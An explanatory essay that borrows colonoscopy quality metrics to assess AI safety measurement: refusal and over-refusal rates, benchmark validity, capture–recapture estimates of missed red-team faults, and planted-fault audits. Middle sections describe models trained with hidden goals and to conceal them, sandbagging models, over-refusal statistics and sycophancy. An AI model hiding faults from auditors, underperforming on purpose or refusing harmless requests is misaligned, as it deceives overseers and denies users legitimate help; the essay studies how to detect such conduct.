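Some doctors are good at finding adenomas but poor at finding serrated polyps. *Serrated polyp detection and risk of interval post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer* (van Toledo, IJspeert and colleagues, 2022) compared the detection rates of 441 doctors in the Dutch screening programme with 305 interval cancers among their patients. The doctors' detection rates for adenomas and serrated polyps were only moderately correlated, at 0.59. Patients of doctors with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) but a low serrated polyp detection rate had a 79% higher risk of interval cancer than patients of doctors who were above the median on both, though the 95% interval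 was wide, from 22% to 163%. A hospital that checked only the ADR would have had no reason to question these doctors.

In a smaller American study, *Clinically significant serrated polyp detection rates and risk for postcolonoscopy colorectal cancer*, Anderson, Hisey and colleagues also found that higher serrated polyp detection rates were associated with fewer later cancers, even among doctors with an ADR of 25% or more. They cite an earlier analysis in which a quarter of doctors with an adequate ADR fell short of the suggested rate for serrated polyps.

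The newest study, *Sessile Serrated Lesion Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk and Mortality* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is less clear. It examined 328,416 colonoscopies in a Californian health system, after which 562 patients developed cancer. Patients of doctors in the top quarter for serrated detection had a 31% lower risk than patients of those in the bottom quarter. However, the link appeared only when patients had symptoms or a positive stool test, not in screening or surveillance. Huang and colleagues also split the data by whether the ADR was above 35%, and found little or no link in either group. Because the two groups gave similar results, they conclude that serrated detection matters independently of the ADR, but finding little or no link in both groups is weak support for that. The case for a partner metric is good, mainly because of the Dutch study, but it isn't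 settled.

Adding serrated lesions to the ADR would be simpler than reporting a second rate, but a doctor who found many adenomas could then miss serrated lesions without anyone noticing. Pathologists often disagree about which polyps are sessile serrated lesions, and Rex cites evidence that pathologists in some centres never diagnose one. The Dutch rate avoids this problem by counting every serrated polyp in the upper part of the large bowel. But it relies on doctors to record the location correctly, so they can game it in a way that they can't game the ADR.

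### AI measures now in use

AI developers commonly use refusal rates, attack success rates, toxicity scores, incident counts and user surveys.

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes this as the usual way to measure safety, though newer work also considers whether the reply is helpful. Refusal rates are precise and easy to measure, but a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

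The refusal rate therefore also needs to be paired with a second metric, the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did better on two of the refusal tests tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. A developer who reported only refusals could present an overcautious model as a safer one. Refusals have little relevance for a companion chatbot, because a lonely user who asks it about its day hasn't made a harmful request.

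A quick check for this weakness is to work out what score a useless system would get. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

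2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

The useless model outscores five of the 21 real models, all of which have some ability to tell safe from unsafe. If the benchmark instead averaged the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe records, the useless model would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

The attack success rate measures how often attempts to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer succeed. It is relevant to deliberate misuse, but it depends on the attacks as well as the model. When Wang and colleagues used a single well-known trick, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish among those 11. Averaging the results of three tricks solved that problem. The rate is a poor measure of harms that need no attacker, such as isolation.

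A toxicity score is a program's rating of how offensive a text is. Developers can score millions of replies this way, but the units have no established meaning. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that cutting a score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily halve the harm. The score can also miss harmful replies that contain no offensive words, such as a chatbot telling a user that nobody else understands them.

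Incident counts, the number of harms that people report after release, come closest to the true outcome. But they depend on how many people use the product and who bothers to report. If reports rise from 40 among two million users to 60 among four million, the count rises by half even though the rate per user falls by a quarter. A company can also lower the count by making its reporting form hard to find. Slow harms may hardly appear in the count, since a person who gradually loses touch with friends has no particular incident to report.

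User surveys, which Rismani and colleagues class as self-reported measures, are the most relevant of the five to isolation because the answers come from the people who might suffer it. But they miss people who stop replying, and users may not connect a change in their lives with the chatbot. The company can also easily manipulate the results if it writes the questions and decides whom to ask and when.

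### Chains of proxies

Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or failure rates. A pass rate gives a rude reply the same weight as instructions for suicide. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Most benchmarks (68%) tested single exchanges, whereas dependence on an AI companion would develop over many conversations.

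Their broader criticism is that many safety scores are proxies of proxies. Designers start with an abstract idea such as safety, choose prompts to represent it, and then reduce the model's replies to a number. The score can lose its connection with harm at any of these steps. For the companion chatbot, the chain runs from lasting isolation to replies that encourage dependence, then to replies to simulated users, and finally to a grader's verdict on those replies. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.7, and each step depended only on the one before, the two ends would have a correlation of only

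0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

One way to bring a score closer to real use is to multiply the failure rate by how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, but self-harm made up about 0.05% of real requests and hate or toxicity about 0.14%. The estimated failures per million requests are

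self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 × 1,000,000 ≈ 11

hate or toxicity: 0.049 × 0.0014 × 1,000,000 ≈ 69.

The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the estimated exposure differs sixfold. These figures still don't measure harm, and one bad reply about self-harm could do more damage than several hateful ones.

### Safety scores that track general capability

A doctor with older patients tends to have a higher adenoma detection rate (ADR) without searching any better, because more of those patients have adenomas. Similarly, a more capable AI model may do better on a safety test simply because it knows more or reasons better.

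*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety benchmarks track general capability. Ren and colleagues calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared these scores with the models' safety scores. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both are higher than the average correlation between the capability tests, which was about 0.68. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on these safety benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

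Some safety scores got worse as capability rose. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, a tendency called sycophancy. The correlation between capability and the safety score for sycophancy was −0.67. Sycophancy is more closely related to the companion problem than moral knowledge is, since a flattering chatbot may be harder to leave.

A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate, because if a harm comes from a model's mistakes, a more capable model may be safer. But the score then adds little to what capability tests already show, and a developer can't use it to tell whether the safety team's work helped. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have one.

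In the latest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, though in some cases the correlation was negative. One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely correlated with results on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, passed the same check, so developers need to examine each benchmark separately.

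Desai and colleagues also found that whether another language model graded the answers predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than whether the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing. Two AI-graded scores may therefore agree because of the grading, so a partner metric is more informative if it is collected in a different way.

### Scoring the companion-chatbot measures

The company can now compare its three measures on relevance, feasibility, resistance to gaming and precision. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking whether a test agrees with an already validated standard. No such standard exists for lasting isolation caused by a chatbot, so the company has to judge relevance by how close each measure is to the end of the causal path.

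With 1,000 simulated conversations and a graded-conversation score of 95%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, not counting the grader's mistakes. Yu and colleagues built a similar test of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems, and their AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred a meaning that the words didn't state. The score should also be used alongside another metric, because a cold chatbot that avoided all personal conversation would do very well on it.

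If 8% of 2,000 users scored 3 or more on the dependence questionnaire, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 9%, which is precise enough to detect a substantial rise.

Time spent with other people is the noisiest of the three measures. Suppose the change in people's weekly hours has a standard deviation of 10 hours. With 200 people in each group, an estimated loss of 1.5 hours would have a margin of error of about 2 hours, so there might be no loss. With 2,000 in each group, the margin would be about 0.6 hours.

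| Criterion | Graded-conversation score | Dependence questionnaire | Change in time with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Poor: tests replies to simulated users | Fair: measures attachment, which may be harmless | Good: one step before isolation |
| Feasibility | Good: quick, and possible before release | Fair: users must answer after three months | Poor: needs two surveys and a comparison group |
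| Resistance to gaming | Poor: the company can train the model on similar conversations | Fair if an outside body runs the survey | Fair if an outside body runs the survey |
| Precision | Good, apart from the grader's mistakes | Good with 2,000 users | Poor with 200 people per group, fair with 2,000 |
| Useful partner | Share of distressed users who get a supportive reply | Change in time with other people | New treatment for depression |

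The company could use the graded-conversation score to check each new version before release, and the questionnaire to follow users afterwards. It should also pay for a yearly study of time spent with other people, with at least 2,000 people in each group. If dependence scores improved while users' time with friends kept falling, the company should give more weight to the fall in time with friends.

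## Measuring how thorough an AI audit is

The closest AI counterpart to the adenoma detection rate (ADR) would measure how good an auditor is at finding faults, whereas the companion-chatbot company's three measures describe the chatbot or its users. The auditor might be a red team (a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses) or a monitor (a person or program that checks conversations after release).

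### Why a count of faults is ambiguous

Suppose a red team reports 12 faults in a model. It may have found 12 out of 15, or 12 out of 60. On average,

faults found = faults present × chance of finding each one,

and the count alone can't separate the two terms on the right. If the same team finds only five faults in next year's model, the model may have improved or the team may have become careless.

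The ADR avoids this problem only because each doctor examines hundreds of broadly similar patients, whereas a red team may have only one model to examine.

Some developers of automated red teams report how many weaknesses their systems find. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "discovery rate", the number of distinct, confirmed weaknesses that a program finds per unit of time. It adds five other measures, including the share of false alarms and the number of threat categories covered. These measures help identify a program that produces many worthless reports, but they don't estimate how many weaknesses it missed.

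Attack success rates are no better for this purpose. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things, much as if they compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. For example, suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time someone tries it. A study that makes one attempt per request will report a success rate of about 1%. A study that makes 50 independent attempts and counts the request as a success if any of them works will report

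1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

False alarms can also make up most of a count. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported a large number of successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple word-matching programs flag about 90% of genuine successes but also about 30% of harmless replies. If 10 attacks out of 1,000 succeed, such a program flags 9 of them and 297 harmless replies, so only about 3% of its reports are genuine. In colonoscopy, a pathologist prevents this problem by confirming each finding before it counts, and an AI audit needs someone to do the same for each fault.

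Auditors can copy the ADR directly when they examine many comparable items. The companion-chatbot company could randomly assign 500 user conversations to each of ten reviewers and have an expert check whatever they flag. If nine reviewers find a confirmed problem in about 6% of conversations and the tenth finds one in 2%, the tenth is almost certainly missing problems. Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than comparing doctors, whose patients differ in age and sex. But the comparison only ranks reviewers against each other, so it can't reveal a problem that all ten overlook. It also doesn't help a red team that has only one model to examine.

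### A second examination

A second examination of the same patient reveals some of what the first missed. In Rex's 1997 study of back-to-back colonoscopies, the overall miss rate was 24%, but individual doctors' rates ranged from 17% to 48%.

These rates are too low, because researchers usually divide the adenomas found only in the second examination by all those found in either, as *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* explains. The size of the error can be estimated. If each examination misses a share *q* of the adenomas in front of it, and the misses are unrelated, the measured rate *m* is

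m = q(1 − q) / [(1 − q) + q(1 − q)] = q / (1 + q),

which gives q = m / (1 − m). A measured rate of 24% then implies a true rate of

0.24 / 0.76 ≈ 32%.

The second examination must also be able to find what the first one missed. Jahn, Bundo and colleagues (2025), in *One in three adenomas could be missed by white-light colonoscopy*, pooled studies that paired an ordinary colonoscopy with one using newer technology. They found a higher miss rate than the 1997 study did, perhaps partly because the newer equipment revealed more of what was missed. Ordinary colonoscopy missed 50% of flat adenomas and 27% of those that stick out from the bowel wall.

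In a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, summarised by the medical education site Omnicuris, seven experienced doctors each examined their own patients twice, 356 patients in all, and missed 20% of the adenomas. The true miss rate may be higher, because a doctor who repeats their own examination may overlook the same flat adenomas twice. The doctors' adenoma detection rates (ADRs) did not correlate with their miss rates. That would be a serious problem for the ADR if it held generally, but seven doctors with similar miss rates are too few to show much of a correlation. MacKenzie and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctors with low ADRs did tend to miss more.

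An AI company that wants a second examination should therefore hire different people, who use different methods and haven't seen the first team's notes. Unlike a doctor, who removes each adenoma during a colonoscopy, the first red team can leave the model unchanged so that the second can find the same faults. The company can then count the faults both teams found and use that number to estimate how many both missed.

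### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose team A finds 30 faults, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team A found 12 of team B's 24 faults, or half. If team B's faults are typical of all the faults in the model, team A found about half of those too, so its 30 faults are half the total:

30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

The two teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, which leaves an estimated 18 that nobody has found. Team A found an estimated 50% of all the faults and team B 40%. These percentages don't depend on how many faults the model had.

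Biologists call this method capture–recapture. They use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake by tagging some and counting the tagged fish in a second catch. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. Here the 95% margin of error is about 19 faults either way, so anywhere from almost none to 37 faults could remain.

Faults in a language model are also harder to count than fish, because two teams may describe the same fault differently. Team A might report that the chatbot discourages a user from going to a party, and team B that it disparages a user's sister. A strict judge would count these as two faults, while a lenient one would count them as a single tendency to turn users against other people. If the strict judge accepted 8 matches instead of 12, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 90. The company should write the matching rules before it sees the lists, and have someone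 outside both teams apply them.

A more serious problem is that the teams may share blind spots. Suppose the model really has 100 faults. Sixty show up in short English conversations, which both teams test, and the other 40 appear only after weeks of use, which neither team tests. Team A still finds 30 of the 60, team B finds 24, and about 12 are found by both. The estimate is still 60, which implies that 18 faults remain unfound, but the real number is 58. The company could not tell from the two lists that the other 40 exist.

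Smaller differences in difficulty matter much less. Suppose a bowel model for training doctors contained 100 flat adenomas and 100 raised ones, and two doctors independently missed them at the rates that Jahn and colleagues report. Each doctor would find 50 + 73 = 123, and they would have about 25 + 53 = 78 in common, for an estimated total of

123 × 123 / 78 ≈ 194.

That is only slightly below the true 200. A company should therefore worry more about kinds of fault that neither team looks for than about faults that are somewhat harder to find.

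When many testers search for faults, a formula published by the statistician Anne Chao in 1984 can estimate how many remain unfound from only two counts: *f₁*, the number of faults that exactly one tester found, and *f₂*, the number that exactly two found. The number still unfound is at least about f₁² / 2f₂. If exactly one tester found each of 40 faults and exactly two found each of another 20, the estimate is 1,600 / 40 = 40 more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's method to a search for changes to a prompt that affect a model's performance. According to the paper, the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the search could eventually have found.

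How often users will run into one of the remaining faults may matter more to them than how many there are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates this risk from the number of faults that testers have met only once. If testers run into faults 1,000 times and 30 of those faults turn up only once, about 3% of future encounters will be with a fault nobody has seen. In simulations with known faults, the average estimate was never below the true figure and was usually close to it (29% against 28% after 25 encounters). The paper recommends testing until the upper limit on this risk is tolerable. However, the simulated testers ran into faults in the same proportions as users, whereas a red team's attacks can be very different from ordinary use.

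### Planting known faults

A company can estimate how thorough an audit is by hiding a known number of faults in a model and counting how many the auditors find. If they find 14 of 20, their detection rate for planted faults is 70%. If they also find 21 faults that nobody planted, and natural faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, the model has around 21 / 0.7 = 30 natural faults, of which the auditors missed about nine. With only 20 planted faults, however, the 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

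*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the exercises described here. It planted one fault in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The 14 faults it used included flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and a secret wish for users to become attached. It taught each fault through either example conversations or documents describing the fault, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit, the agent questioned the model and submitted ten guesses about its fault, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

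The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had another AI model write many different opening passages for the audited model to continue. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the fault. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. For the hardest combination, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. One tool, which altered the audited model's internal workings to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

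An average detection rate can hide blind spots. Using ordinary conversation, the agent recognised models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 audits, but models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. If each audit has a 1 in 16 chance of finding that fault, five repeats would still all miss it

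(15/16)⁵ ≈ 72%

of the time. Two of the other tools found it in 15 of 16 audits. Changing the method was far more useful than repeating the audit.

When auditors get ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, they can easily succeed by raising false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested for false alarms by including harmless models. One team prepared five models, two of them with a planted fault that made them score below their ability on some tests. It also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were faulty. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one faulty model and accusing all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, when it could also retrain the models, it got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from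 random guessing.

Taylor and colleagues note that five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. Other human auditors did better in an earlier exercise cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. But a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a faulty one.

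The main objection to these exercises is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. They may be easier to find, because narrow training tends to leave recognisable traces inside a model, or harder, because Taylor and colleagues' first team was trying to fool the second. Planting a fault can also create new ones. An error in the training data caused some of Sheshadri and colleagues' first models to continue past the end of a reply and invent the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the audit transcripts they checked, nearly all of them from models that had gone through one of the two kinds of concealment training. An auditor could have learned to recognise altered models by that quirk without finding the planted fault. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

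The results are therefore more useful for comparing auditors and tools than for predicting how many natural faults an auditor will find. They show that an auditor can miss a fault more than half the time, even when it knows there is one.

### What a clean result proves

AI companies often report that a model passed a test without a single harmful reply. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the model's rate of harmful replies is either *p₁*, which would be unacceptable, or *p₀*, which would be acceptable. The chance that one prompt gets a harmless reply is 1 − p, so the chance that *n* independent prompts all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing this chance under the unacceptable rate by the same chance under the acceptable rate gives the likelihood ratio:

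(1 − p₁)ⁿ / (1 − p₀)ⁿ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result gives

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

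Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model was unacceptable should lower it to 0.77 / 1.77, or about 44%. The test provided very little evidence, because even the worse model had a 59% chance of passing. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%. The same 520 prompts then provide good evidence, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful replies on average.

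In the table, the acceptable rate is always half the unacceptable rate. The last column shows how many clean prompts it takes to cut the odds by a factor of ten.

| Unacceptable rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Even a weak test rules out high rates of harmful replies. If 520 prompts produce none, a company can be 95% confident that the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends publishing that limit instead of only saying that the test found no harmful replies.

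The significance of a single harmful reply depends on which rates are being compared. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, one harmful reply in 520 multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 1.54. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result multiplies those odds by about 0.15, because one harmful reply is much closer to the 2.6 expected at the lower rate than to the 5.2 expected at the higher one. In both cases, the reply proves that the model can produce such output, which may be reason enough to act if the harm is grave.

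### When the prompts aren't independent

The formula assumes that each prompt is a separate chance to discover the fault. Test designers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, that weakens the likelihood ratio from 0.07 to about 0.46. Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the formula gives only an approximation.

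When an audit asks each question several times, the share of questions that draw a harmful reply can differ from the share of replies that are harmful. Anthropic tested Claude 2, a model from 2023, on 328 prompts with five replies to each, and reported that four prompts had drawn a harmful reply. Kaur points out that this does not give the share of the 1,640 replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

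If a skilled attacker sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, they count as one trial because they are not independent. The assumption of independence also fails when a model recognises a test, since all its good replies may then have the same cause.

Independent prompts can still be unrepresentative of real use. Kaur compared the common test sets AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, using a measure of shared vocabulary. The average similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts but 0.057 between them and the real requests. Some of this difference is intentional, because both test sets imitate attackers. But a clean result on them is weak evidence of how a chatbot treats a lonely user in ordinary conversation.

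The same formula works for a whole audit if *p₁* is the chance that the auditor reports a fault in a faulty model and *p₀* is the chance that the auditor reports one in a sound model. Tests with planted faults and harmless decoys can measure these rates. Suppose an auditor detects 35.5% of faults, as the *AuditBench* agent did with ordinary conversation, and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.645 / 1, or about 0.65. At the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest models, the ratio is 0.78, so a clean audit would be about as uninformative as the 520 prompts were at a rate of 0.1%.

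If an auditor flags 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, a faulty model is only 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, times as likely as a sound one to pass a single audit. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this ratio at a rate of 0.1%. But if the auditor also flags 85% of sound models, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.15, or 0.67, so a clean audit is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. Kaur notes that very few laboratories report how often their procedure catches a model known to have the fault, and without that rate nobody can tell how strong the evidence from a clean report is.

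### Auditing the companion chatbot

The company fears that its chatbot discourages users from seeing their friends. Before release, it could make 40 copies and train 20 of them to do this. The behaviour should be subtle, because the *AuditBench* agent reliably found the models that sought emotional attachment just by talking to them. Some copies might discourage friendships only when a user mentions an argument, and others only after many conversations. The other 20 should get harmless extra training, so that the auditors can't identify the faulty copies just by noticing signs of alteration.

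Suppose an outside team flags 16 of the faulty copies and 2 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. If the team then examines the real chatbot and reports no fault, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.22,

which lowers a 50% suspicion to about 18%. With only 20 faulty copies, the true detection rate could be as low as 58%. In that case the suspicion would fall only to about 32%.

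Suppose the company relies on a fixed set of prompts and wants a tenfold reduction in the odds that the share of replies discouraging friendships is 0.1% rather than 0.05%. It needs 4,602 independent prompts with no bad replies, or about 8,700 if it writes them in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1. Either way, it should hire a second team with different methods and compare the two lists of faults. It should also publish each team's detection and false-alarm rates alongside any clean result.

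## Checking the detection rate against cancer registries

An auditor who finds 80% of planted faults is good at finding faults, but that doesn't show that removing them protects anyone. Gastroenterologists had the same problem with the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in 2002, because nobody had yet checked it against later cancers.

Clinics and screening programmes record which doctor examined each patient, and cancer registries record every cancer diagnosed in a region or country. Researchers link the two sets of records, group the patients by their doctor's ADR, and compare how often cancer later appears in each group. They usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of cancer in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 0.5 means one group develops cancer at half the rate of the other.

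### The first study, eight years late

Polish researchers published the first study of this kind in 2010. It covered 45,026 people examined by 186 doctors in a screening programme. Over 188,788 person-years, 42 of those people developed an interval cancer. The researchers compared three groups of doctors with those whose ADR was at least 20%.

| Doctor's ADR | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
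| Below 11% | 10.94 | 1.37 to 87.01 |
| 11% to 14.9% | 10.75 | 1.36 to 85.06 |
| 15% to 19.9% | 12.50 | 1.51 to 103.43 |
| 20% or more | 1 (comparison group) | |

Taken at face value, patients of doctors below 20% had more than ten times the risk. But the intervals are enormous, probably because the comparison group had hardly any cancers. If two groups have *a* and *b* cancers, the 95% interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

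k ≈ exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

If the comparison group, the patients of the best doctors, had one of the 42 cancers and each of the other three groups had about 14, then *k* is about 7.6 and the interval around 10.94 runs from 1.4 to 83, very close to the published one. In that case, one more cancer in the comparison group would have cut all three ratios roughly in half. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a low ADR goes with more cancer, but it gives almost no information about how much more.

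The Polish study also can't show that 20% is a special value. The three lower groups had nearly equal ratios, so risk appears to drop suddenly at 20%, the target the US task force had chosen in 2002. However, *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) points out that only 14% of the Polish doctors reached 20%. With so few doctors in the top group, nobody could tell whether the risk kept falling at 30% or 40%.

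The Polish researchers used the same patients to test a second metric, the share of examinations in which the doctor reaches the far end of the large bowel. Specialists had recommended both metrics, but only the ADR had a clear link with cancer. This is weak evidence against the second metric, because with only 42 cancers the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link.

By then, doctors had been working towards an ADR target for eight years. Some of the delay was unavoidable. At the Polish rate of about 2.2 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years, it takes nearly 190,000 person-years to observe even 42 cases. But official bodies continued to endorse uses of the ADR before the evidence supported them. By 2014 specialist societies recommended an ADR of at least 25% in men and 15% in women, and the US agency that runs Medicare had proposed the ADR as a measure for doctors to report.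 Corley and colleagues noted that data to validate those thresholds were still lacking. Evidence that patients do better when a doctor's ADR rises did not appear until 2017, fifteen years after the original recommendation.

### 136 doctors in California

Corley and colleagues studied far more cancers. They linked cancer registries to the records of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health organisation that serves about 3.3 million people a year. The colonoscopies took place between 1998 and 2010, and the 136 doctors had ADRs ranging from 7.4% to 52.5%.

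Two figures appear for the size of this study because some colonoscopies were excluded from the analysis of later cancers. The doctors performed 314,872 eligible colonoscopies. Corley and colleagues removed 8,018 in which cancer was diagnosed within six months, because they treated those cancers as detected, and 41,882 with less than six months of follow-up. That left 264,972 colonoscopies in 223,842 patients. The researchers calculated the doctors' ADRs from only the 57,588 screening examinations, about 420 per doctor.

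Patients developed 712 interval cancers during 927,523 person-years of follow-up. The rates were 9.8, 8.6, 8.0, 7.0 and 4.8 per 10,000 person-years, from the fifth of doctors with the lowest ADRs to the fifth with the highest. After Corley and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and reason for examination, patients of the top fifth had a 48% lower risk of an interval cancer than patients of the bottom fifth (95% confidence interval 31% to 61%) and a 62% lower risk of dying from one.

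Each additional percentage point of ADR went with a 3% lower risk, a hazard ratio of 0.97. These reductions multiply, so a difference of ten points gives

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74,

or a 26% lower risk. The middle doctor in the bottom fifth had an ADR of 16.6% and the middle doctor in the top fifth had 38.9%. Over that gap of 22.3 points, the formula predicts a ratio of 0.51, almost exactly the 0.52 that Corley and colleagues found by comparing the two groups directly. They saw no threshold beyond which a higher ADR stopped mattering.

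The evidence is weakest for screening patients, for whom the metric was designed. Only 90 of the 712 cancers followed a screening examination, and the link among those patients was borderline, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.00 per point. Most of the evidence comes from people who had symptoms or earlier growths. This gap matters less because doctors with high ADRs in screening also tended to have high ADRs in the other patients, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.75. *All Exam ADR Performs Similarly to Screening ADR in Predicting Post Colonoscopy Colorectal Cancer* (Anderson, 2025) also reports that an ADR covering all examinations predicts cancer about as well as the screening ADR.

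The study could not show why patients of high-ADR doctors did better. Corley and colleagues had no data on how well patients had emptied their bowels, and they suggest that doctors with low ADRs may also remove growths less completely. Some of the interval cancers may already have been present at the colonoscopy. The gap between the top and bottom fifths of doctors was 60% for cancers that appeared within three years and 39% for later ones, though the confidence intervals overlap. *Association Between Adenoma Detection Rate and Prevalent Colorectal Cancer Detection Rate*, which covers 1.73 million colonoscopies, is consistent with this explanation because it found that doctors with higher ADRs also detected more existing cancers. An existing cancer that a doctor misses is counted as an interval cancer when it is diagnosed later. Part of the difference between doctors may therefore reflect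 earlier diagnosis rather than prevention. Earlier diagnosis is also valuable, but it doesn't depend on removing adenomas.

Corley and colleagues estimate that if doctors moved from the bottom fifth of ADR to the top fifth, they might prevent one interval cancer over ten years for every 213 colonoscopies. At 9.8 cancers per 10,000 person-years, about 0.98% of patients in the bottom group would have an interval cancer within ten years, and a 48% reduction would prevent cancer in 0.47% of patients, or one in 213. The estimate holds only if the higher ADR, or whatever doctors do to achieve it, causes the lower risk.

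*Quality Assurance of Screening Colonoscopy in Austria and Europe* also gives a 3% lower cancer risk for each extra point of ADR. In the Austrian data, a doctor's low ADR raised the risk of later cancer about as much as a patient's high-risk growths did. GI & Hepatology News' *Endoscopist skill found to predict short-term post-colonoscopy cancer* gives a 6% reduction per point for cancers within three years in the Dutch programme, where patients' high-risk growths had no link with those cancers.

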